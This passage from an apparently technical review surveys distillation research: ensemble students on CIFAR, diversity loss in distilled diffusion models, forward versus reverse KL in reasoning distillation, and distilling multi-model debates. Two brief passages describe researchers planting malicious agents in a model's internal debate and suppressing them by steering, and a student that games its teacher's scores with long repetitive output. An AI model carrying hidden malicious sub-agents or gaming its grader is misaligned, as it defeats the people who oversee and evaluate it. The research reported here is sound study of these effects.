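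- Specialists that all grade the same prompts by reverse KL should pull the student towards answers that none of them prefers. Sending each prompt to one specialist should remove most of the loss, except on prompts that need several skills.
- Among converged students of the same teacher, a worse fit under forward KL should come with higher entropy. If a student's entropy falls below its teacher's on the training data, then either training has not converged or the objective was not forward KL.
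- The damage from merging should grow with the square of the distance between the models. Adding specialists' updates in full should beat averaging them only to the extent that the updates affect different inputs.
- Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should leave the odds between equally rewarded methods unchanged and should multiply them exponentially when rewards differ. If equally rewarded methods still disappear, the cause is in the training process, and a better reward formula alone may not fix it.

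## Experiments with image models: ensembles and generators distilled into one network

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups used image classifiers to test whether a distilled student can keep its teachers' disagreement as well as their average prediction. Much of this work used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The networks were tiny by current standards. One ensemble of 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers had 13.7 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100,000 times as many. In 2026 researchers asked a similar question about image generators, which developers distil to make them faster.

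### Three designs for the student

The simplest student has a single output, which learns the members' average prediction but not their disagreement.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained a student to predict the spread of the members' predictions as well. For each image, the student outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The proportions of the outputs give the average prediction, and a larger total means the members agree more closely. With two classes, outputs of 63.3 and 36.7 describe members that all give the first class a probability near 0.633, with a disagreement below 0.01 bits. Outputs of 0.633 and 0.367 have the same average but describe members that are mostly confident and split between the two classes, with a disagreement of about 0.43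 bits. Training adjusts the outputs to make the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under the Dirichlet.

Hydra, the design from Tran and colleagues, represents each member separately, with a small head for each one on top of a shared body. The loss for the single-output student and the loss for Hydra differ in where the averaging happens:

Single output: KL((1/M) Σ pₘ ‖ s)

Hydra: (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ sₘ)

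Here pₘ is the prediction of member m, s is the single student's prediction and sₘ is the prediction of head m. Only Hydra's loss compares a prediction with that of an individual member.

Hydra trains in two phases. In the first, one head learns the ensemble's average prediction until training converges. Tran and colleagues then copy that head so that there is one for each ensemble member, and train each head to match its own member. Without the first phase, training sometimes failed to converge. However, the heads are identical when the second phase begins, so only differences between the members' predictions on the training images can drive them apart. If the first phase works perfectly, the loss at the start of the second is exactly the members' disagreement on those images. When the members hardly disagree there, separating the heads can hardly reduce the loss.

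### How much disagreement the students kept

Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 networks. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network got 30.4% of test images wrong and the ensemble 26.3%. The single-output student and the Dirichlet student had similar accuracy, each getting about 28% wrong.

The models differed more at spotting unfamiliar images. Malinin and colleagues mixed the test images with scenes from another dataset and used each model's uncertainty to tell them apart. When one image of each kind was compared, the ensemble's members disagreed more on the unfamiliar one 88.4% of the time. The Dirichlet student scored 83.8%. The single-output student, which could use only its total uncertainty, scored 73.8%, slightly less than an ordinary network's 75.6%. When distillation also used some images from outside CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student reached 86.5% and the single-output student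 80.6%.

The Dirichlet student was better at ranking the images than at reproducing how much the ensemble's members disagreed. In tests on CIFAR-10, it was consistently more uncertain than the ensemble about unfamiliar images. The members' predictions may form separate clusters, which a Dirichlet often cannot represent. With two classes, a Dirichlet can have a single hump or concentrate near 0 and 1, but it can't have separate humps at 0.2 and 0.8.

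Tran and colleagues compared Hydra with the Dirichlet design, using ensembles of 50 networks. They measured the average gap between a student's disagreement and the ensemble's. On rotated MNIST images of handwritten digits, the gap was 0.053 for Hydra and 0.294 for the Dirichlet student. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, it was 0.098 for Hydra and 0.088 for the Dirichlet student, but neither design was clearly better because both figures varied so much over three runs.

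The levels of disagreement on CIFAR-10 give a less favourable picture of Hydra than its gap might suggest:

| CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy | Member disagreement | Parameters, relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.1055 | 100% |
| Single output | 89.3% | undefined | 2% |
| Dirichlet | 87.3% | 0.0280 | 2% |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.0074 | 28.7% |

A student whose 50 heads all gave the same prediction would have a gap of 0.1055, barely worse than Hydra's. Hydra's heads had about 7% of the ensemble's disagreement, and the Dirichlet student had about 27%, so having a separate head for each member did not by itself preserve the differences between members. Hydra was still the most accurate of the three students, so its extra parameters were useful.

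### Members that agree on their training images

The training images probably explain much of this. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* that large classifiers often reach almost zero error on their training data. Each ensemble member then assigns nearly all its probability to the correct label, so the members' predictions are almost identical on these images, which developers normally reuse for distillation. Their predictions may still differ on new images, but the student isn't trained on those differences.

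They addressed this by altering the training images slightly. For each image, they picked one teacher and a random direction in which to shift its predictions. They calculated which change to the pixels would produce that shift most efficiently and moved the image a small step that way. The same change tended to push the other teachers' predictions in different directions, which exposed their disagreement. The student network shared most of its weights among several subnetworks, each of which learned from one teacher.

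On CIFAR-100 with four teachers, the student trained on unaltered images matched an ensemble of about 1.6 independently trained networks, judged by the probability it gave to correct labels. Training on the altered images raised this to about 3.3 networks and increased accuracy from 80.5% to 81.9%, compared with 82.5% for the full ensemble. Adding ordinary random noise to the images did not help. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the student went from matching 2.0 networks to matching 2.5.

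The method lowered the student's accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from 72.7% to 70.8%. Nam and colleagues also tried changes designed to make the chosen teacher wrong, which reduced accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 94.0% to 93.3%. Teaching the student disagreement that comes mainly from teachers' mistakes apparently doesn't help.

In a follow-up, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) targeted the student's weaknesses by looking for image changes that made the teachers disagree while the student's subnetworks still agreed. After training, they averaged the subnetworks' weights to get one ordinary network. This worked because the subnetworks started identical and a penalty kept them close. On CIFAR-100, the resulting network was 80.0% accurate, compared with 79.1% for a standard single-output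 student, and processed each image in about a quarter of the time the four-member ensemble needed.

Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 6.7 percentage points instead of 13.0. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single factor removed much of that advantage, bringing the errors to 4.1 and 4.6 points. The members' differences helped to train the averaged network, but it has only one output, so nobody can recover those differences from its predictions.

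### Students that do not even match the average

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that a student often can't learn the target it is given. They distilled a five-member ensemble on CIFAR-100 into a student with the same architecture as one member. Even with the best training setup, the student chose the same top class as the ensemble on only 86% of test images. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble almost as much. Much of the 86% may therefore come from the student and ensemble both being right, rather than from successful copying.

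Students with exactly the same architecture as a single teacher also failed to match it, so lack of capacity is not the main reason. More varied training data helped the students agree with their teachers slightly more on new images, but made the training targets harder to match. Longer training helped little. In a test with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

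Stanton and colleagues then started the student's training from points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Starting 25% of the way to the teacher's weights, the student still settled on a different solution, but starting 37.5% of the way, it found the teacher's solution and agreement reached nearly 100%. The student could therefore represent the teacher, but ordinary training did not find the right weights. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights made no measurable difference to its predictions.

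Failing to match the teacher doesn't necessarily make a student less accurate. When the teacher was a single network of the same size, some students were more accurate than the teacher because they failed to copy it. Among students trained on ensembles, those that matched the teacher most closely were the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

The result also makes Hydra's disagreement harder to interpret. Two heads can differ because the ensemble members they were trained to match differ, or because each head makes different errors in matching its member. Comparing only the total disagreement would not distinguish these cases.

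### Image generators and the choice of loss

The image generators in the 2026 studies are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. With the same prompt, different starting noise should produce different pictures. Distillation trains a student to do in perhaps four steps what its teacher does in 50. The teacher is a single model with no ensemble members to preserve, so these studies test only whether the student keeps the teacher's range of outputs.

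Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, distilled the same teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student design with three different losses:

- DMD2 moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's using an approximation of reverse KL. It also has an adversarial term, in which a second network learns to tell the student's pictures from real ones and the student learns to fool it.
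- ADD uses an adversarial loss without DMD2's distribution matching.
- MeanFlow trains the student to follow the teacher's average direction of travel from noise to picture.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 pictures and calculated the expected best score among k of them, a graded version of coverage. At the end of training, the DMD2 and ADD students scored higher than the teacher when k was small but lower when it was large. ADD, for example, scored higher up to 16 pictures and lower at 32 and 64. MeanFlow scored higher than the teacher throughout. As training continued, the DMD2 student's pictures for the same prompt became much more alike, while MeanFlow's pictures hardly changed in variety.

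DMD2 lost coverage, as would be expected of a student that is trained with reverse KL and cannot fully match its teacher. But the experiment does not prove that reverse KL was responsible, because DMD2 also contains an adversarial term and ADD lost coverage without any distribution matching. Stronger guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely, worsened DMD2's decline, but the decline also occurred at the weakest setting.

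Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared five released students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student beat its teacher when each drew one picture. Within 256 pictures, the teacher caught up in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved LCM-SDXL, whose loss also trains the student to follow its teacher's path. The five student-teacher pairs differ in much besides their losses, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

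Coverage can also miss a loss of variety. On three prompts that the released model SD3.5-Large and its student both satisfied every time, the teacher's pictures were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart in embedding space as the student's.

### Repairing the first step

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, looked for the point where this variety disappears. They took a four-step student trained by distribution matching and replaced its first step with the corresponding part of the teacher's process, leaving the other three steps unchanged. For one model, SD3-Medium, a score for how different the pictures looked rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the teacher's 0.269. The later steps could evidently still produce varied pictures when the first step gave them varied starting points.

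Running the teacher for the first step is slow, so a small trained correction takes its place. The correction adds fixed offsets inside the network during that step and is trained on 8,000 pairs of prompts and starting noise. For a student of FLUX.1-dev, the correction has 233,472 parameters, about 0.002% of the model. It raised the diversity score from 0.158 to 0.234, closing about 90% of the gap to the teacher. In a video model, it closed 56% of the gap.

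The repair slightly lowered the FLUX student's scores on models of human preference and made the video model follow its prompts a little less closely. The diversity score counts any visible difference, even one that does not produce a valid alternative. On SD3-Medium the repaired student scored 0.294, again above its teacher, so a higher score does not always mean a closer match to the teacher. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the video result does not by itself show better coverage of what the prompts ask for.

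Still, the repair is far too small for the student to have learned a new range of pictures from it, so the frozen network must already have been able to produce most of the variety. Varying the first token had a similar effect in the language models that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

### Why chains of reasoning may behave differently

A student network can have enough capacity to represent its teachers' differences and still fail to learn them, because the training examples don't reveal those differences or because the loss function doesn't reward keeping them. This probably applies to language models too, though the amount of diversity lost and the best remedies may differ.

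Each image in the classifier experiments had one correct label, so disagreement among the ensemble members was useful mainly as a warning that some might be wrong. When a student model is distilled for reasoning, the diversity it loses may include a valid method of solving the problem.

Differences between teachers may be easier to distill when the teachers write out their reasoning. Teachers that all solve a training problem can still write different solutions, so training a student on the full text exposes it to their different methods even when the final answers agree. The student also needs no separate heads, since one output can represent a mixture of teachers. If the student is trained only on final answers, however, the problem that Nam and colleagues found with training images should return.

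The repair of the first step may transfer less well to language models. In the generators that Tang and colleagues studied, all the randomness for a given prompt comes from the starting noise. A language model makes a new random choice at every token, so it can abandon a method halfway through a solution, even if its openings are varied. Stanton and colleagues also found that students matched their teachers poorly in one test on language, but those students only labelled film reviews as positive or negative, so there was no line of reasoning to preserve.

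## Experiments on distilling reasoning into a smaller or later model

A language model can learn from a teacher's reasoning by copying the teacher's solutions, which minimizes a form of forward KL, or by on-policy distillation, which usually minimizes reverse KL. In some experiments, students lose part of their range of reasoning during training or end up with a narrower range than their teachers. In others, they learn to solve problems they could not solve before.

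### Choices that the training text leaves unexplained

A written solution shows the path its author took but seldom includes the reasons for rejecting others. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these missing reasons cause much of the loss of coverage. They call a point a "fork in the road" when several continuations could work and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to choose between them.

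The simplest test uses artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem defines variables in terms of one another, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3, and asks for the value of one of them. The definitions form two long chains that start from the same known variable, and only one chain leads to the target. Working forwards therefore requires choosing a chain at the first step. The training solutions always start on the right chain, but they leave out the search that would justify the choice. Working backwards from the target requires no such choice, because each variable has only one definition.

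Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 examples for 16 passes through the data. With backward solutions, both models soon reached nearly perfect coverage at every k and kept it. With forward solutions, pass@1 rose throughout, but coverage at larger k rose and then fell, more steeply as k increased. The models also became very confident about the first step, even when they chose the wrong chain.

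Confidence can reduce coverage without reducing accuracy. For example, a model that picks a chain at random and then calculates correctly has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If an irrelevant cue instead makes it always use the same chain for a given problem, and that chain is right for half the problems, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. The trained models seem to use such cues, since changing the order of the definitions, which makes no difference to the problem, could make them switch chains.

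To test whether forward solutions were harder to learn for some other reason, Nguyen and colleagues added a sentence to each one that named the right chain and listed the variables linking it to the target. Both models' pass@32 then reached 100% and stayed there until training ended. The added sentence traces the path back from the target, so it supplies much of what a backward solution does. But the calculation still ran forwards, which suggests that the missing explanation caused the loss, not the direction. Forward and backward solutions differed in the same way under reinforcement learning.

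### Half prose, half code

Real solutions to mathematics problems contain similar choices. Nguyen and colleagues combined two existing collections of solutions to questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. One collection is in prose, and the other consists of Python programs written by the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers built two training sets, each half prose and half code. Each problem had a solution in only one of these modes in the first set, and in both in the second.

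With one mode per problem, pass@1 rose throughout training, but coverage at large k peaked early and then fell sharply. With both modes per problem, coverage held steady apart from a small drop at large k. The same difference appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model.

To see what had changed, they measured how often each model wrote code for each test question. Models trained on one mode per problem increasingly wrote almost only code for some questions and almost only prose for others. Models trained on both modes per problem continued to mix them on the same question. A model can therefore use both modes across a benchmark but have only one available for a given question.

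The training loss favours this behaviour because, when a training problem has a single solution, the loss is lowest if the student gives that solution all of its probability. A student that fits its data perfectly would therefore use code on every problem that came with code and prose on the rest. On new problems, it confidently guesses which to use from the features it associated with each. The earlier prediction, that a student uses each method about as often as its training data did, has to be applied to each problem separately.

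The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having two modes. Two solutions to the same problem also make either one harder to memorize, and two different solutions in prose might have helped as well.

### Suppressed or erased

Nguyen and colleagues recovered coverage by varying only the first token, which suggests that training had suppressed the other lines of reasoning without erasing them. They also tested DeepSeek's released R1-Distill models, which were trained on a mixture of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which often include backtracking and checks, and more direct ones by DeepSeek-V3. Starting a solution with "Okay" reliably led to a long one with many checks, while other openings could lead to much shorter ones. Across three of these models and four mathematics benchmarks, the opening changed accuracy by as much as 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

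The models often chose the less suitable style. On sums in unusual number bases, they usually reasoned directly by default, and an opening such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they reasoned at length when a short answer would have been more accurate.

However, the first token may matter less for recovering coverage. A more common way to get varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities at every token. After one pass through the training data, varying the first token worked much better, with a pass@8 of 73% for the Qwen model against 62% at a temperature of 1.3. But at the last checkpoint compared, where the loss of coverage is the problem, the two methods were within two percentage points for both models at every k reported.

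Neither method changes the model's weights, so the comparison still suggests that the lost coverage was suppressed rather than erased. But the recovered coverage doesn't show how many different reasoning methods came back.

### Fewer uncertain tokens in on-policy distillation

When the student generates the text, the teacher can only score reasoning paths that the student already produces, and reverse KL barely penalizes the student for leaving out the others.

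In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way. They had both models solve problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and recorded the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step. Entropy was at least 1.0 for 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. Each model wrote its own solutions, so the two figures come from different texts. The comparison also doesn't show whether distillation lowered the student's entropy, because it doesn't include the student before distillation.

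Their remedy keeps reverse KL at every token and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is the case for roughly 15% to 20% of tokens. At those points, the student has to give some probability to each of the teacher's 16 most likely continuations. The resulting student had a share of high-entropy tokens much closer to the teacher's. It also scored higher than ordinary on-policy distillation, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

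| Student | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Gain in pass@8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 | 5.05 |

Coverage improved more than accuracy, as it should if the method preserves alternatives. On AIME, the advantage also grew as k increased.

Jin and colleagues also tried simply rewarding the student for high entropy, which worked less well than their method. The student's average entropy was about as high, but its predictions at uncertain points were further from the teacher's, and its pass@8 on the MATH500 benchmark was 86.0%, compared with 87.6% for their method. Spreading probability over arbitrary tokens raises entropy without reproducing the particular alternatives to which the teacher assigns probability.

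There is less evidence that the extra term has to be limited to uncertain tokens. Adding forward KL at every token matched the method's pass@8 on two of the four benchmarks tested and beat it on a third, the 2025 AIME, by 20.0% to 16.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

The same experiments included students trained on solutions written by the teacher. For the 4-billion-parameter student, ordinary on-policy distillation gave higher average accuracy than this method on five of the six benchmarks and tied on the other, but training on the teacher's solutions gave higher pass@8 on five of the six. The two smaller students showed no such trade-off.

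### The divergence matters more than who writes the text

Those two training methods differ in which model writes the text and in the direction of the KL divergence, so either difference could explain the trade-off. To separate them, Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using forward or reverse KL on text written by either the student or the teacher. They then measured the entropy of the student's solutions to MATH500 problems.

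Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as the effect of switching divergence. So on-policy distillation usually lowers entropy because it usually uses reverse KL.

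The size of the teacher made almost no difference. That may not hold for other model families, because all three teachers were distilled from the same larger models and had nearly the same entropy. Zucchet and Linderman also ran each combination only once, with one very small student.

### Students that gain coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions to produce it. The distilled model had clearly higher coverage at every k. In the paper's other experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning had higher coverage than their base models at small k but lower coverage at large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a student new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher.

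*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same gain in coverage but explains it differently. DeepSeek's student was trained on up to 800,000 of R1's responses, which very likely contained mathematics it had not seen before. The paper therefore tested another student whose training aimed to teach a pattern of reasoning but no new knowledge. This student's accuracy improved, but its coverage did not. The paper concludes that distillation raises coverage only when it adds new knowledge.

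A more controlled test suggests the opposite. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts to control exactly what each model knew. Each fact is a table of random digits, so a model can't work out an entry it has not learned. Some problems apply the tables in a chain, where each step uses the previous result. Others form a tree, where the model has to work out separate branches and then combine them.

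The starting student had learned 20 tables and could follow chains, but almost always failed on trees. One teacher had also learned to solve trees, and another had learned five more tables. Tang and Yang distilled each teacher into a copy of the starting student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. They repeated this with four base models.

Students of the tree-solving teacher averaged 79% accuracy on new kinds of tree, and their pass@32 was 88%. Accuracy was below 1% in a control where the teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. The trees used only tables the students already knew, so the students gained coverage without learning new facts. That contradicts the rule in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, unless a skill counts as knowledge.

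The new facts hardly transferred. Students of the other teacher correctly answered only 13% of single-step questions about the extra tables, with a pass@32 of 16%. Tang and Yang attribute this to reverse KL, which weights each error by the probability the student gives to a token. A student that hasn't learned a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the loss. With forward KL, accuracy on these questions rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Who wrote the training text made little difference. For the trees, by contrast, training on the student's own text helped in most comparisons, and forward and reverse KL both worked.

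They also tried Jin and colleagues' remedy on Qwen3-4B, but it raised accuracy on the new facts only from 11% to 14%. That method adds forward KL only where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, and a teacher usually predicts a fact it has learned with high confidence. The method can preserve several likely continuations, but it does much less to transfer a fact that only the teacher has learned.

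### Students that only become more reliable

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found no gain in coverage. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and both teachers were versions of that model with further reinforcement learning. With the better teacher, the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the original student caught up with the distilled one as the number of attempts increased.

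Cui and colleagues gave the starting student 768 more attempts at every problem that only a distilled student had solved in 256 attempts, and checked the solutions by hand. After this, the distilled students had solved no problem that the starting student had not. The starting student had solved 73 problems and the distilled students 65 and 63. The gap between these totals exaggerates any loss from distillation, because the starting student got extra attempts only on problems where it was behind. The results are therefore weaker evidence that distillation made some problems unsolvable than that it failed to make new ones solvable.

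The choice of teacher may explain the result. A teacher made by applying reinforcement learning to the student itself may have few solutions that the student could not already produce. Its main advantage would be producing the good ones more often, and the student learned to do the same. With the better teacher, the student's success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems it could already solve. The student's responses to the same problem also became somewhat more alike.

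Another run shows that a student can converge on a kind of response its teacher rarely gives. After training, 99.4% of responses from the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, hit the length limit and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and none for the teacher, Qwen3-4B. Yet the teacher rated the student's long, repetitive early responses highly, probably because repetition makes each next token easy to predict. Training reinforced them, and the student's responses to the same problem became much more alike. Leaving out responses that reached the length limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points.

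### Compared with the teacher or with the starting student

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Jin and colleagues found fewer uncertain tokens than in the teacher, while Yue and colleagues found higher coverage than in the model before distillation, and both can easily be true of the same student. Yue and colleagues did not include the teacher, R1, in their comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's range the student kept. Nguyen and colleagues report that coverage fell from a third baseline, its peak partway through training. Coverage can fall from that peak and still finish above its starting point.

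Whether entropy rises or falls also depends on the baseline. Zucchet and Linderman examined the OLMo 2 models before and after fine-tuning on written examples, which uses forward KL. Forward KL leaves a model with more entropy than its training data, but the fine-tuning data had so little entropy that the models still ended up with less than they had before fine-tuning.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives coverage for the starting student, the distilled student and the teacher. It uses on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models, and averages coverage over three mathematics benchmarks with 32 or 48 attempts per problem. The models either answer directly or first reason at length. For the second mode, the students had already learned the format from a set of short solutions:

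| Student and mode | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 73.6% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
| 1.7B, direct | 64.6% | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| 0.6B, direct | 51.2% | 59.3% | 86.9% |
| 4B, long reasoning | 76.8% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 66.4% | 62.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.6B, long reasoning | 59.1% | 52.1% | 95.5% |

Each of the six students had lower coverage than its teacher, so by this measure none kept its teacher's full range of reasoning. Four of them had higher coverage than before distillation, and that is the natural comparison for someone who wants a better small model.

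Some of the gains do not reflect better reasoning. The 0.6B model that answered directly made most of its coverage gain on GSM8K, where it learned to write its answers down properly. On hard problems, the clearest gain was for the 4B model with long reasoning, which raised its coverage on the 2026 AIME from 40% to 70%. Problems that a student had never solved before distillation contributed at most an eighth of its gain in average accuracy, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems it had solved before.

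Early in training with long reasoning, the students largely stopped ending their solutions, which also partly explains the two falls in coverage. For the 0.6B model, the share of training responses that ended their reasoning fell from 58% to 11% within a few steps. The teacher gave stopping a high probability where a student had already stopped, but in a typical response that ran on, that probability never rose above about one in ten million. Distillation therefore kept many of the stops that followed a correct answer and removed most of the others, and few of the smallest model's stops followed a correct answer. Many of its unfinished solutions contained the correct value early on, but the model kept writing without presenting it as the answer, so *Solving Without Stopping* counted those attempts as failures.

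## Experiments on distilling a debate between models into one model

When several models debate, the record contains their first answers, their criticisms of one another and their revisions. A student model can learn from the final answers alone, the full transcript, or individual steps graded by another model. These three kinds of training data contain very different amounts of disagreement.

### How a debate becomes training data

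*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with five copies of one model, such as Qwen3-32B. The copies debate each question for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree. A judge model then discards every debater whose final answer doesn't match the reference answer. This produced about two million solutions to 342,000 questions from three mathematics datasets and one dataset of medical exam questions.

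Luo and colleagues trained students in four ways:

- **Answers only:** the student sees reference answers without any reasoning.
- **One solution:** the student imitates the reasoning of a debater that reached the correct answer.
- **Several solutions:** the student imitates up to three correct solutions per question, which a judge model picks for their different reasoning.
- **Graded steps:** a reward model scores the steps in the student's own solutions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring solutions more likely.

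No student learned from the full transcript, so the experiment can't show whether training on the argument itself helps. The selection favours solutions in which a debater corrects its own mistake after criticism. But these mistakes appear in the students' training data only as errors the debater gives up, and unresolved disagreements never appear.

Debate may remove some variety before distillation begins. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), teams of models from different families scored 3.41 and 2.89 for diversity on two sets of creative tasks when they voted, but 3.29 and 2.63 after a standard debate. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also reports that debaters can lose facts and viewpoints as they converge, a loss that a score for the final answer doesn't show. A student could therefore copy a debate perfectly and still have less variety than the debaters had at the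 start.

### Answers, solutions and graded steps compared

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems after training on questions from the same dataset. The debaters for the last three columns were instances of Qwen3-32B.

| Student | Before training | Answers only | One solution | Several solutions | Graded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 81.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
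| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 63.6% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

Training on answers alone made four of the five students worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. These answers came from the dataset, but the debates' answers would have been the same after filtering.

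Luo and colleagues favour graded steps because they improve accuracy most consistently, and they did help all five students here. However, training on several solutions worked better for four of the five. It raised average accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 3.3 for graded steps and 1.8 for one solution. It also took much less compute, about 8 hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter student, compared with about 20 hours on eight GPUs for graded steps. Some of the differences are very small. For example, graded steps helped Qwen3-8B answer only about 12 more of the 1,319 test questions correctly.

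The advantage of several solutions over one is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, in which students kept more coverage when each training problem had a solution in both prose and code. But Luo and colleagues did not count how many methods their students used on the same problem, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the different methods survived. The students trained on several solutions also had more text to learn from, which could have raised their accuracy.

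Using 10 or 20 copies as debaters instead of five improved Qwen3-8B only slightly, while Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that the smaller student lacked the capacity to absorb more varied reasoning. When the debaters were five different models, Gemma-7B gained 1.9 to 2.7 points on GSM8K, depending on the training method. When they were five copies of Qwen3-32B, it gained at least 3.6 points with every method, whichever of the four datasets supplied the questions. There is no sign that variety helped, but the comparison doesn't show that it was harmful, because the teams also differed in strength.

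The reward model may also score steps from an unusual but valid method lower than steps from the majority's method. It learns by comparing one debater's step with steps from the others, and its training favours steps that fit the debate's consensus.

A separate judge model scored the students' reasoning on 100 examples. The score for checking intermediate results rose from 2.41 before training to 4.04 after training with several solutions and 4.07 after training with graded steps. These students evidently check their work more, but a model can do that using a single method. In the paper's own example, a problem about counting coloured eggs, all five debaters do the same calculation, so the student has no disagreement to learn from. The distilled student writes that calculation out once and confirms it.

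### Separate agents inside one network

*Latent Agents* (Yi, Mueller and Lee, 2026) trains one model to carry out a debate internally. The first stage of fine-tuning teaches the model the structure of a debate. The second uses length limits and rewards that change during training to teach it to work without writing out the long exchange. Across several models and benchmarks, the trained models matched or beat visible debate while using up to 93% fewer tokens.

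They then examined the trained models with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of activity while a network generates text. They found directions in the network's activity that corresponded to the perspectives of different agents. They also trained malicious agents into the internal debate, then suppressed them by steering against their directions. This controlled the harmful behaviour with less loss of general performance than steering the base models did.

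These directions are evidence that separable internal representations can survive distillation, but they show only what the model can produce when a researcher intervenes. A model may have a direction for a sceptical agent and not use it when solving an ordinary problem, just as it may have a direction for writing in French and never use it on an English question.

It remains open whether the agents still disagree without prompting and whether their disagreement changes the answer. Researchers could test this on questions where the original debaters disagreed. They could first check, without steering, whether the agents' directions are active together and favour different answers. They could then suppress one agent at a time and count how often the final answer changes. If suppressing a dissenting agent never changes the answer, the model has kept that agent's perspective but doesn't use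 it to decide.

### Dialogue that develops without a debate

Kim and colleagues studied reasoning models that had not been trained on debates. They used a judge model to estimate how many distinct voices, or perspectives, each piece of reasoning contained. The judge then filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise and assigned every word of the reasoning to a voice. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence for a creative task, the judge found seven voices, including one that proposed wordings and another that checked them against the original. It found only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

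Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

They also intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a student distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler features, to find a feature that was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model's task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model question itself, shift perspective and express conflicting views more often.

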